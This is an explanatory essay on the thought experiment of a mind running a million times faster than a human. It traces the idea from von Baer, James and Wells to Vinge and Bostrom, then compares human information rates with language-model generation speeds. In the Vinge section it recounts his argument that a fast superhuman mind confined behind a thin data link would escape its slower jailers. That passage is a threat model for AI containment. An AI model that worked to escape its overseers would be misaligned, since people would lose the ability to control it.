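# Minds that think a million times faster than ours: what they would be like and whether the comparison makes sense

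## What is the thought experiment of the fast mind?

The fast mind is a thought experiment about a mind that works just as a human mind does, only much faster. It has the same memories, habits and mistakes, and its thoughts come in the same order, but each step is faster, usually by a factor of a thousand or a million. The question is what else changes. A biologist, a psychologist and a novelist had all tried the idea by 1901. Since the 1990s, it has mostly been used by people who write about artificial intelligence, for a rather different purpose.

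The speed-up factor is the number of times faster that a mind runs than an ordinary human mind. Clock time is time as a clock beside the mind would measure it (some writers prefer "objective time"). Multiply the two and the result is subjective time, the amount of thinking that fits into the interval:

subjective time = speed-up factor × clock time

A million seconds is about 11.6 days, so a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours does about 11.6 days of human thinking every second. Subjective time in this sense is only elapsed time multiplied by the speedup. Showing that a second would also feel like 11.6 days to such a mind would take a separate argument.

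| | Factor of 1,000 | Factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time in 1 second | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 11.6 days |
| Subjective time in 1 minute | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1.9 years |
| Subjective time in 1 hour | 41.7 days | 114 years |
| Subjective time in an 8-hour day | 333 days | 913 years |
| Subjective time in 24 hours | 2.7 years | 2,738 years |
| Clock time for 1 subjective year | 8 hours 46 minutes | 32 seconds |
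| Clock time for 80 subjective years | 29 days | 42 minutes |

These are elapsed hours, including nights and weekends, so a mind that never rested would get more done in them than a person does. At a million times our speed, eight hours would be equivalent to eight million hours, or about 4,000 years of work for someone working 2,000 hours a year.

The experiment also needs something that stays at the old speed. If a mind, its body and everything around it sped up by the same factor, the mind would still have the same number of thoughts during each event, and nobody in that world could notice a difference. So anyone describing the experiment has to choose what speeds up and what doesn't, and most of the disagreement between versions comes from that choice.

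### Von Baer's short lives

The idea goes back at least to a speech that the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer gave in October 1860 to open the Russian Entomological Society. The speech, on the right way to look at living nature, is printed in *Reden gehalten in wissenschaftlichen Versammlungen* ("Speeches Given at Scientific Meetings"), a collection whose preface dates from 1864. Von Baer argued that people think of an animal or a plant as a lasting thing because they measure it with too short a ruler. They took their units of length from their own feet and paces, and they take their unit of time from themselves as well. He defined that unit as the time a sense impression needs to reach consciousness. He put it at about a sixth of a second, or a tenth at the quickest, which gives a person six to ten moments of life per second.

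Von Baer then imagined a human life cut to a thousandth of its length, so that 80 years, or 29,200 days, became 29 days. He stipulated that such a person would have as full an inner life as ours, because the pulse would also run a thousand times as fast and six to ten perceptions would still fit between beats. This person could watch a musket ball in flight. If he were born at new moon, he would see the moon grow, shrink and disappear by his old age, and he would conclude that the nights were going to stay dark. He would know of snow only from his ancestors' writings, and might well doubt them.

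Von Baer then shortened life by another factor of a thousand, to 40 minutes, or 42 at most, which he noted is a millionth of the original. (This is correct, since 29,200 days contain about 42 million minutes.) Humans who lived this briefly would never see grass or flowers change. They wouldn't see animals move either, and could only infer the motion, as people infer the motion of the stars. A philosopher of this race, born at six on a summer evening, watches the sun sink and warns his grandchildren that a deadly cold is coming, and perhaps the end of the world. Every sound that people now hear would be too low for him. Von Baer wondered whether these humans might hear light instead, but then noticed that light, at several hundred trillion vibrations a second, would be too fast even for an ear a million times quicker than ours.

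He also imagined the reverse. If a life were slowed down a thousandfold, it would last 80,000 years, and each year would seem to pass in eight and three quarter hours. If it were slowed another thousandfold, a whole year would contain only 189 perceptions. The sun would then look like a glowing arc that rises and falls with the seasons, instead of a ball crossing the sky.

Von Baer had no doubt that the slow observer sees nature best, so in this first version of the thought experiment, the fast mind gets the world wrong. In his view, nature has unlimited time to work in, so no measure of time can be too long for it. The slow observer sees what von Baer took to be the truth, that nothing in living nature lasts except the process of change and the laws it follows.

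The philosopher who watches the sun sink goes wrong because he lives only 42 minutes, not because his senses are fast. Someone with equally fast senses and an ordinary life of 80 years would see more than 29,000 sunrises and would expect the sun to rise again. Von Baer changed the rate of perception and the length of life together so that each life would hold the same number of moments, between 15 and 25 billion by his figures, and the only difference left would be how nature looked. He gave his fast people no new sense, sharper eyes or deeper insight into things. Nearly every later version keeps that restriction, but most drop the shortened life.

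### James's retelling

William James summarized the lecture in one paragraph of his chapter on the perception of time in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined that people could note 10,000 events in a second "instead of barely 10, as now". If a life still held the same number of impressions, it might last a thousandth as long, less than a month, and nobody would see the seasons change.

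James mentions only a thousandfold speedup, but some of the effects he lists belong to a millionfold one. He says animals would move so slowly that people would infer their motion and never see it. In von Baer's lecture, this is true for the human whose life lasts minutes. At a factor of a thousand, a person out walking would cover about 1.4 millimetres per subjective second, roughly a snail's pace, which is still visible. James also describes the moon as "almost free from change", although von Baer's human who lives for a month sees it wax and wane completely and builds a false theory on it. James makes a slip in the reverse case too, when he says that winters and summers would pass like quarters of an hour for a being slowed a thousandfold. Three months divided by a thousand is more than two hours.

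None of this weakens James's point, which was about real creatures. He thought that animals might differ enormously in how much duration they feel and in how finely they divide it, and that it would be rash to deny that something like von Baer's cases, apart from the 80,000-year lives, exists among them. Von Baer had used the cases to correct people's view of nature, and James turned them into a hypothesis about other minds.

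### Wells and the uses of speed

In H. G. Wells's story *The New Accelerator* (1901), Professor Gibberne is looking for a stimulant that will let a person do two or three times as much as everybody else in the same time. He says the one he finds speeds a person up "many thousand times". He and the narrator drink it and feel quite normal, but when they climb out of the window, the seaside town around them seems almost motionless. A cyclist is frozen in front of a puff of dust, a bee moves through the air at the speed of a snail, and the music of the band on the promenade has become a low rattle.

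Wells's figures imply a smaller speedup than Gibberne boasts of. The narrator's heart beats a thousand times a second, and he and Gibberne run at two or three miles a second. Both figures fit a speedup of about a thousand.

In Wells's story, the drug speeds up the whole body, including the heart, lungs, muscles and brain, but nothing outside it. When the two men run, friction with the air scorches their clothes and they narrowly escape catching fire. Wells also kept von Baer's link between the pace of life and its length. The narrator works out that a man who took the drug regularly would be an adult at eleven and senile not long after thirty.

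Wells added practical uses for the speed. Before the drug exists, the two men discuss who would pay for it: a statesman in a difficult position, a doctor with a difficult case, a barrister, a student before an examination, and a duellist. Von Baer's fast people only look at things, and he apparently never considered that they might get something done while the rest of the world seemed to stand still.

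It is uncertain whether Wells knew the earlier versions. In *Speed and Photography*, the neurologist Oliver Sacks wondered whether Wells had read James, or even von Baer. Sacks also observed that all these descriptions work like film, since a camera that takes more or fewer frames per second than usual does what von Baer did to his imagined observers. Von Baer gave his lecture decades before cinema existed, so he must have reached the idea by counting rather than from film.

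### Weak superhumanity and speed superintelligence

When writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea, they left out the body. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, argued against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the audience to imagine being locked at home with only a thin data link to the outside, where the jailers think a million times more slowly. He said the prisoner would surely find a way to escape within some years of the prisoner's own time. By the table above, each of those years lasts 32 seconds for the jailers, so ten years of planning would last a little over five minutes for them.

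Vinge called this "fast thinking" weak superhumanity. He distinguished it from strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind than a human one, and doubted that speed alone could turn weak superhumanity into the strong kind. His example was a dog's mind run very fast.

Vinge says the fast prisoner would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which keeps a trace of the old link with lifespan. At a factor of a million, three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years. Vinge gives no reason at that point, but later in the talk he suggests that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At his factor, a few thousand years pass in a day or two, so the prisoner may burn out even sooner than he says.

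A transhumanist *FAQ* drafted in 1998 kept the division between faster minds and qualitatively better ones, calling them weak and strong superintelligence, but warned that the two might not be easy to tell apart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term most writers now use, speed superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines as one that "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". Bostrom distinguished it from two other kinds, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, also explains. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and is good at jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, whether or not it is fast.

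Bostrom's illustrations all concern output. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a passage in which a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours reads a book in a few seconds, writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and has hours to watch a dropped teacup fall. A mind running a million times faster does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Von Baer's calculation gives the same figure, because a millennium divided by a million equals a year divided by a thousand. Both come to about eight and three quarter hours, the time in which his slow observer lived through a year. Von Baer used the figure in 1860 to describe how much of nature's change a slow creature could take in at once, and by 2014 Bostrom was using it to describe how much work a machine could do in a day.

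Von Baer tied quick perception to a short life and asked how nature would look. Vinge and Bostrom ask a different question, and they speed up the thinking while leaving the lifespan more or less unchanged, so the fast mind lives through far more than a person does. It lives long enough to see the seasons change, unlike von Baer's observer, but the wait feels much longer to it than to us.

Writers have also arrived at a factor in different ways. Von Baer reached a million by taking a thousandth of a thousandth, and said he chose such large steps to make the difference striking. Vinge introduced his million with the word "say". More recent writers get their numbers from hardware. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimated that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and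 Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second. These ratios compare parts, and a ratio between whole minds is harder to obtain.

### One mind at two speeds

Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a mind an "em." The argument depends only on such a model being possible.

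Suppose the model computes the brain's state moment by moment. On one computer, it takes a second to compute one second of brain activity, so its speed-up factor is 1. On a computer a thousand times faster, the same model takes a millisecond. If both runs receive the same inputs at the same points in the sequence, and the program has no element of chance, they pass through identical states in the same order. The same person has the same thoughts in both runs, which differ only in how much clock time they take. The fast mind therefore takes the same steps as a human one and is no cleverer.

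A fast mind needs fast inputs. If it watched ordinary video from a camera, the wait for each new frame would feel very long. *Superintelligence 5* mentions Bostrom's remedy, that such a mind might be tiny or live in a virtual world. A simulated room can run at the same rate as the person inside it, so the person's surroundings are sped up too, whereas Wells sped up only the body.

The comparison is harder for machines that are not brain emulations. A machine that reached its answers by different steps than a brain would share no obvious unit with it, and somebody would have to decide whether to count switching events, words or finished tasks. Those counts can differ by many orders of magnitude, so anyone who hears that a machine thinks a million times faster than a person can reasonably ask what was measured.

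We also can't tell from the emulation what thinking at that speed would feel like. Von Baer simply stipulated that the shortened life would be just as full. A mind that did 11.6 days of thinking in one second might feel 11.6 days pass, or only a second, or there may be no fact about how long it feels.

Vinge could predict that the prisoner would escape because he had imagined a human being locked in a house, with human reasons for wanting to leave. He thought the world such minds would go on to make was largely unknowable. If they can fit a century of deliberation into one of our hours, people might foresee very little of what they do.

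## How fast does a human think, and in what units?

The figure of a million comes from comparing the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, sends at most a few hundred electrical pulses a second, against billions of switches for a transistor. With 200 pulses for the neuron and two billion switches for the transistor, the ratio is:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

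Signals also travel faster in a computer. The fastest nerve fibres carry a pulse at about 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times as fast. Signals in real wires are somewhat slower than light, and at two thirds of its speed the ratio is about 1.7 million. "A million times faster" is a round number below all of these ratios.

The switching ratio depends on which neurons we pick. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, and using that rate gives a ratio closer to a billion. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil compares neurons that fire 1 to 100 times a second with a chip that ticks a billion times a second, which gives a ratio between ten million and a billion.

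Erdil mainly objects that a tick of the chip's clock doesn't correspond to any useful piece of work. On the A100, an Nvidia AI chip, a tick lasts about 0.7 billionths of a second. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 millionths of a second, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 140,000 ticks. Erdil estimates that a model needs about 200 of these in a row, or 20 milliseconds, to write each token (a unit of text, about three quarters of a word).

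A person can respond to a signal in about 300 milliseconds, during which a neuron that fires 200 times a second fires only 60 times. If each neuron in a chain has to wait for the one before it, the chain can't be much more than a few hundred neurons long. The brain makes up for this with billions of neurons working in parallel.

For any particular task, then, the speed ratio has two factors:

speed ratio = (time per brain step ÷ time per machine step) × (brain steps in sequence ÷ machine steps in sequence)

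Comparing neurons with transistors gives only the relative speed of each step, but the time a task takes also depends on the number of steps. If a machine's steps are ten million times faster than a brain's but it needs a million times as many, it finishes in a tenth of the time.

### Ten bits a second

Instead of counting steps, we can measure how much a whole person gets done. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, *Neuron*, 2024) collects measurements from almost a century of experiments and competitions. It concludes that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion.

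A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two bits pick out one possibility in four, and ten bits pick out one in 1,024. If a good player can regularly identify the object someone is thinking of with twenty questions, that person has chosen among about a million objects, which is 20 bits.

Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and a word has about five letters. A letter would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely, but English is so predictable that each new letter settles only about one bit of uncertainty. So the sum is:

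2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

Meister put this more simply in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, writing that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. The figure of one bit per letter is an estimate. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, an introduction to information theory, gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5, which would put the typist at 10 to 15 bits a second. Zheng and Meister support the lower figure by pointing out that typists rely on the predictability of English for their speed and slow down sharply when the letters are random.

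To test whether the typist is limited by finger speed, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information first and act on it later. In the Speed Cards contest, players study a shuffled deck and later recall its order. A deck of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders, so knowing the order takes about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of just under 18 bits a second. In another contest, the record holder memorized 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. Tommy Cherry, who solves Rubik's cubes blindfolded, spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting a cube that could have been in any of roughly 2^65 positions, which is about 12 bits a second. None of these people had to move quickly while taking in the information, yet none exceeded about twice the typist's rate.

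Laboratory experiments give similar rates. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, and varied the number of lamps from two to ten. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, as we'd expect if people handle information at a constant rate. Later experiments put that rate at about 5 bits a second, so each doubling of the number of lamps adds about a fifth of a second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) found that the mental process that selects what to attend to handles at most 3 to 4 bits a second. People pointing with a computer mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

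The sensory figure comes from the eye. A cone, the cell we use to see in good light, has a voltage range of about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it can signal about 100 distinguishable levels, and it can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for noisy channels converts this to 270 bits a second per cone, or 1.6 billion for the eye's six million cones. Rounding that to a billion and dividing by ten gives the ratio of 100 million, which Zheng and Meister regard as possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science.

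That number is smaller if we measure at the optic nerve, because the retina has already compressed the picture. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report a lower figure of about ten million bits a second, which other researchers obtained by recording from guinea pig retinas and scaling up to the human eye. With this lower figure, the gap between intake and behaviour is a factor of a million, a hundred times smaller than the headline figure.

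### What the ten bits leave out

Information theory doesn't say what counts as a different action. Suppose somebody scratches a toe. An observer who records the movement to the nearest micrometre will distinguish far more possible movements than one who records it to the nearest centimetre, and will report a higher bit rate for the same scratch. Zheng and Meister deal with this by requiring a task. They write the information rate as

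I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second, and H(A|C) is what remains of it for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For a typist who makes no mistakes, anyone with the manuscript can predict every key, so H(A|C) is zero and the whole of H(A) counts. Whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds makes no difference to the text, so it doesn't count at all.

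Most of the published criticism is about what this rule excludes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and his colleague Andrew Pruszynski later published the objection in *Nature Neuroscience*. In Xie and Alanwar's summary of the objection, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei did call the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

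Zheng and Meister had anticipated part of this. They discuss kittens raised seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens' brains had adapted to edges within a 40-degree range instead of 180 degrees, a change of only about 2 bits (log₂(180/40)). Meister also told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that fast unconscious processing was possible in principle but that he knew of no example. The kitten result is a good reply to the claim that the brain unconsciously stores everything it sees. It doesn't answer Sauerbrei, whose point was about keeping a body upright from moment to moment, which nobody has yet measured as a task with a right answer.

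Matt Angle, who writes for the brain-implant company Paradromics, estimates the information needed to describe a person's posture in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He takes 14 major joints, allows each ten positions, and samples them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits a second. Paradromics sells high-capacity connections to the brain, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The calculation also treats every combination of positions as equally likely at every moment, although a joint's current position limits where it can be a tenth of a second later. Counting 4.7 bits for each typed letter makes the same mistake by treating all 26 letters as equally likely. The true figure is probably well below 465 bits a second, though it could still be well above 10.

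Angle's better argument uses an imaginary fairground game. A screen shows a cat or a dog, and the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog. By Zheng and Meister's measure, each picture is worth one bit. But the player also has to see the animal in a cluttered photograph, judge the distance, and correct the throw as it happens. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly describes 10 bits per second as the rate at which people update their high-level choices, while the body and the lower parts of the nervous system carry them out. Jiang adds that these measurements can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour. The memory contests make such a stream less plausible, but they only measure what a person can later report.

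The bit rate also measures throughput (total work per second), not serial speed (how quickly one step can follow another). People seem to handle only one deliberate task at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be much smaller if a person could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second. That person would process 10,000 bits a second but wouldn't finish any single thought sooner.

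Zheng and Meister analysed an experiment in which a tethered fruit fly steered in response to a moving background, and calculated a rate of 0.6 bits a second. By that measure, a person is about sixteen times faster than a fly, although the fly was steering in only one dimension, so its true rate may be higher. Reaction speed and information rate are different quantities, so an animal such as a fly can react quickly while carrying little information per second.

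### From a thousandth to ten billion

The information rate of speech can depend heavily on the level of description. Talking carries about 39 bits a second if we count sounds and about 13 if we count words, according to *What Needs to be Known* (2025), which compares human language with animal communication. A comfortable speaking rate for a presentation is 160 words per minute. Ordinary readers read non-fiction at 238 words per minute, and the average typist in a study of 168,000 volunteers typed 51.

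Estimates of the brain's computing power vary much more. Erdil uses a common figure of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, roughly the same as an H100, Nvidia's newest AI chip when he wrote. The brain needs only 20 watts for this, while the chip needs 700. He points out that this much arithmetic could run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, so a shortage of operations can't be why people talk at under three words a second.

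The figure of 10^15 assumes that only signals between neurons count as operations. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* starts from molecules instead. It estimates that the brain has about 10^11 cells, each with at least 10^7 proteins or other working parts, for a total of at least 10^18 parts. Even if each part performed only one operation a second, the brain would be a thousand times faster than the chip.

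The table compares these measures with a computer's figures for the same things. The last column shows how many times faster the computer is.

| Measure | Human | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, one for each working molecule | 10^18 | 10^15 (H100) | 0.001 |
| Choosing a chess move at top human level, 1997 | Minutes | Orders of magnitude longer (home computer) | 0.01 or less |
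| Information taken in | 1.6 billion bits/s (one eye) | 100 million bits/s (home Wi-Fi) | 0.06 |
| Operations per second, as arithmetic | 10^15 | 10^15 (H100) | 1 |
| Speaking, or producing text | 2.7 words/s | 37 words/s (50 tokens) | 14 |
| Typing, or producing text | 0.85 words/s | 37 words/s (50 tokens) | 44 |
| Reading | 4 words/s | At most 750 to 7,500 words/s (H100) | 190 to 1,900 |
| Responding to a signal | 0.3 seconds | 4.5 microseconds (one small matrix multiplication) | 67,000 |
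| Speed of signals | 120 m/s | 200 million m/s | 1.7 million |
| Information passed on | 10 bits/s | 100 million bits/s (home Wi-Fi) | 10 million |
| Switching | 200 times/s | 2 billion times/s | 10 million |
| Multiplying two ten-digit numbers | At least 10 seconds | About a nanosecond | 10 billion or more |

The Wi-Fi and matrix multiplication rows are less fair comparisons than the others, because Wi-Fi only moves information without making decisions, and a single matrix multiplication doesn't recognize anything. The reading figure is an upper limit that assumes the chip wastes no time. It is much higher than the writing figure because a language model can process all the words of an existing text at the same time but has to write new ones in order. The text speeds are based on Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second, which applies to the chips of that time. He assumed fewer words per token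 than the table uses, and estimated that the model was about 20 times as fast as a quick typist.

No computer in the table is a million times faster than a person at something most people would call thinking. The rows with ratios near a million compare signals, switches and data links. The ratio for multiplication is far above a million, but few people would count a pocket calculator's multiplication as thinking.

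### Two runs of the same mind

The choice of unit doesn't matter when we compare two runs of the same brain emulation at different speeds. A run that is a thousand times faster gets through a thousand times as many simulated pulses, words, decisions and multiplications each second.

An emulated typist running a million times faster than a human would type two million words a second, respond to a signal in 300 nanoseconds, and produce ten million bits a second, which a home Wi-Fi connection could carry. All three measures rise by the same factor, so nobody would need to decide which one was the real speed of the typist's thought.

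When two minds differ in design, how much faster one is than the other can vary from task to task. If engineers gave the thousandfold emulation a calculator that put answers straight into its memory, it could do long multiplication billions of times as fast as a person, but it would still do everything else a thousand times as fast. People also differ in this way. Someone who types 120 words a minute is 2.4 times as fast as the average typist, but may be no quicker to brake when a child runs into the road.

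None of these units settles the comparison for every pair of minds. Zheng and Meister chose bits per second partly because it applies equally to neurons, people and machines, though they say it is only one possible framework. But the rate has to be measured on a particular task, and it changes with the task. Operations can be counted without choosing a task, but someone has to decide whether an operation happens in a molecule or between neurons. Conscious thought has no agreed unit.

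The most useful measure is probably the time each mind takes to do the same job to the same standard. The standard matters because machines can often trade quality for speed. A reply beneath Erdil's post gives the example of chess in 1997, when the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A home computer could also play that well, but only with orders of magnitude more thinking time than a human player had. It could produce a bad move instantly, so someone who measured only the time per move would have called it faster than Kasparov.

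This method gives a definite ratio, but only for one job at a time. An average over many jobs depends on which jobs are included, and a list with a lot of arithmetic will favour the machine enormously. When machines play the strategy game StarCraft against people, the organizers limit them to a rate of actions that a human can sustain. This equalizes actions per minute, but not how much each player computes between actions.

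Strictly, then, a single speed-up factor can only compare two runs of the same mind. In practice the requirement could be a little looser. If a machine of a different design did nearly everything that people do, to the same standard, and did each of those things between half a million and two million times faster, we could reasonably say that it thought about a million times faster than we do. The phrase would be meaningful because the ratios for different tasks would be similar, whereas the ratios in the table differ by a factor of ten trillion.

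## How fast do machines think now, and could one run a million times faster?

People and language models both produce words, so their speeds are easy to compare. In August 2026 a leading model began writing at about 200 times the speed of ordinary speech, and a much smaller model on a chip built for it writes nearly 5,000 times as fast as we talk. Nobody has built a machine that writes a million times as fast, and nobody has emulated a human brain at any speed. We can still use the speed of light, the heat chips give off and the cost of chips to estimate whether a mind could run a million times faster than ours.

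### One token after another

A language model takes all the text so far, passes it through a stack of layers and produces one more token. It adds that token to the text and starts again. It can't begin the hundredth token until it has the ninety-ninth, so the serial speed of a reply depends on how many times per second the model can repeat this loop. The same hardware can generate replies for hundreds of other people at the same time, and its throughput is the total number of tokens it produces per second across all replies. Adding a second identical computer doubles the throughput, but each reply takes as long as before.

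In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil estimated that a model takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token before starting the next, which allows 50 tokens a second. A typical model has about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that have to happen in order, and a multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people, although they were much better at working in parallel.

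He suggested comparing total arithmetic instead of clock speeds. Eight billion people at 10^15 operations a second each come to 8 × 10^24 operations a second. If all the world's AI systems together did far more than that, he thought we could fairly call their thinking faster in an important sense. But this comparison measures throughput, and a large number of slow thinkers could produce a huge total even if each took a long time to reach a conclusion.

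One reply proposed a weaker claim than the one Erdil was attacking: whenever a machine-learning system can do a task as well as a person, it can also do it significantly faster. The claim leaves out hand-written programs such as the chess engines of the 1990s. It's plausible for language models, but it would be true even if they were only three times faster than people, rather than a million.

Erdil's 50 tokens a second is well below what the chip's circuits allow. The same chip can finish a very small multiplication in 4.5 microseconds, and 200 of those in a row take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. No useful model could run on that chip using only multiplications that small, but the gap between 50 and 1,100 shows how much of the delay came from trying to keep the chip busy.

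### From 50 tokens a second to 17,000

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. These figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, so Erdil's estimate was still about right for ordinary customers.

The fast service runs on unusually large chips made by Cerebras. On a conventional graphics chip (GPU), the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit in separate memory chips and have to travel to the processor again for every token. This transfer causes most of the delay. Adding more GPUs doesn't necessarily help, as Cerebras (2026) explains, because the chips have to exchange results at the end of every layer. Each extra GPU leaves less work for the others but slows the exchange, so past some point adding more makes the reply slower.

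Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. The chip is about 21.5 centimetres on each side and has 44 gigabytes of memory right beside its 900,000 processing cores. The cores can read this memory at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a second, fast enough to get through all of it in about two microseconds. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras puts a few of the model's layers on each, and every token passes through the wafers in turn. According to Cerebras, the model has the same weights and numerical precision as on the standard service, so the two services are close to a real case of one mind running at two speeds.

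GPUs have become much faster too. Nvidia used eight of them to run a model of 400 billion weights at more than 1,000 tokens a second for a single user. One of its methods was speculative decoding, in which a small, quick model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Checking tokens is faster than generating them because a model can process many at once, so some of the serial work becomes parallel. Erdil had assumed one pass per token. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that in October 2026 OpenAI released an Ultrafast version of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which runs on Nvidia's GPUs at up to eight times the standard speed.

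Other systems are faster still, usually with smaller models. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. The startup Taalas gets over 17,000 tokens a second by building the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, directly into the silicon, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. That model has only eight billion weights, and running a different one requires a new chip. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026, and Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) questions whether models will stay the same long enough to make such chips worthwhile.

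The table converts these rates into words, at three quarters of a word per token, and compares them with a person speaking at 160 words a minute.

| System | Tokens per second | Words per second | Times speaking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate | 50 | 37 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 40 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 560 | 210 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras wafers | 981 | 740 | 280 |
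| Cerebras's 2027 target for the largest models | 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 12,750 | 4,800 |
| A million times speaking speed | 3.6 million | 2.7 million | 1,000,000 |

To reach the last row, a model would have to produce a token every 280 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), about 4,700 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) describes a plan to double the speed every year for the next several years, but reaching this rate would take about twelve years of doubling. A model with 200 multiplications in a row would have 1.4 nanoseconds for each, or two ticks of the clock in Erdil's example. Moving data from one wafer to the next takes at least 2 microseconds even on the company's newest system, the CS-4, according to Cerebras (2026), and the model would have to produce seven tokens in that time. A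 language model that wrote a million times as fast as we speak would need a different design, with far fewer steps in sequence or many more tokens from each pass.

A millionfold advantage in throughput is much easier to get. Cerebras is aiming for its 2027 system to generate 3 million tokens a second per megawatt on the largest models. At that rate, a system drawing 1.2 megawatts would produce as much text as a million people talking at once. But that text would be split among at least 700 simultaneous replies, because the company expects no single reply to exceed 5,000 tokens a second.

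Words per second also overstate how much faster the work gets done. When Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on whole tasks, Ultrafast finished a set of legal, financial and engineering jobs 5.6 times faster than the standard service, and very hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. If the writing was 14 times faster throughout, about 12% of the original time on the professional jobs went to something other than writing. Even a model that wrote instantly would have finished those jobs only about nine times faster.

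### How much faster could text get?

Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that present speeds are nowhere near the physical limits. In one demonstration, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, writing 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Branwen wouldn't be surprised if engineers could cut that to about 10 milliseconds, the time a battery-powered virtual-reality headset takes to redraw its whole scene.

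Making a model run a million times faster would take many separate improvements. A programming language designed for models could express the same program in fewer tokens. Engineers could shorten the model's written reasoning, merge several of its layers into one, and use extreme cooling to run the chips at higher clock speeds. They could also wire the weights into the circuits, which Taalas has now done for a small model.

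Going from 1.5 seconds to 10 milliseconds is a 150-fold speedup. If the model in the demonstration spent the whole 1.5 seconds writing, it wrote about 2,250 tokens. Writing them in 10 milliseconds would mean 225,000 tokens a second, about 63,000 times the speed of speech, so even Branwen's optimistic guess is a factor of 16 short of a million. It's also unclear how well the improvements would combine. For example, merging a model's layers leaves fewer steps for a faster chip to speed up.

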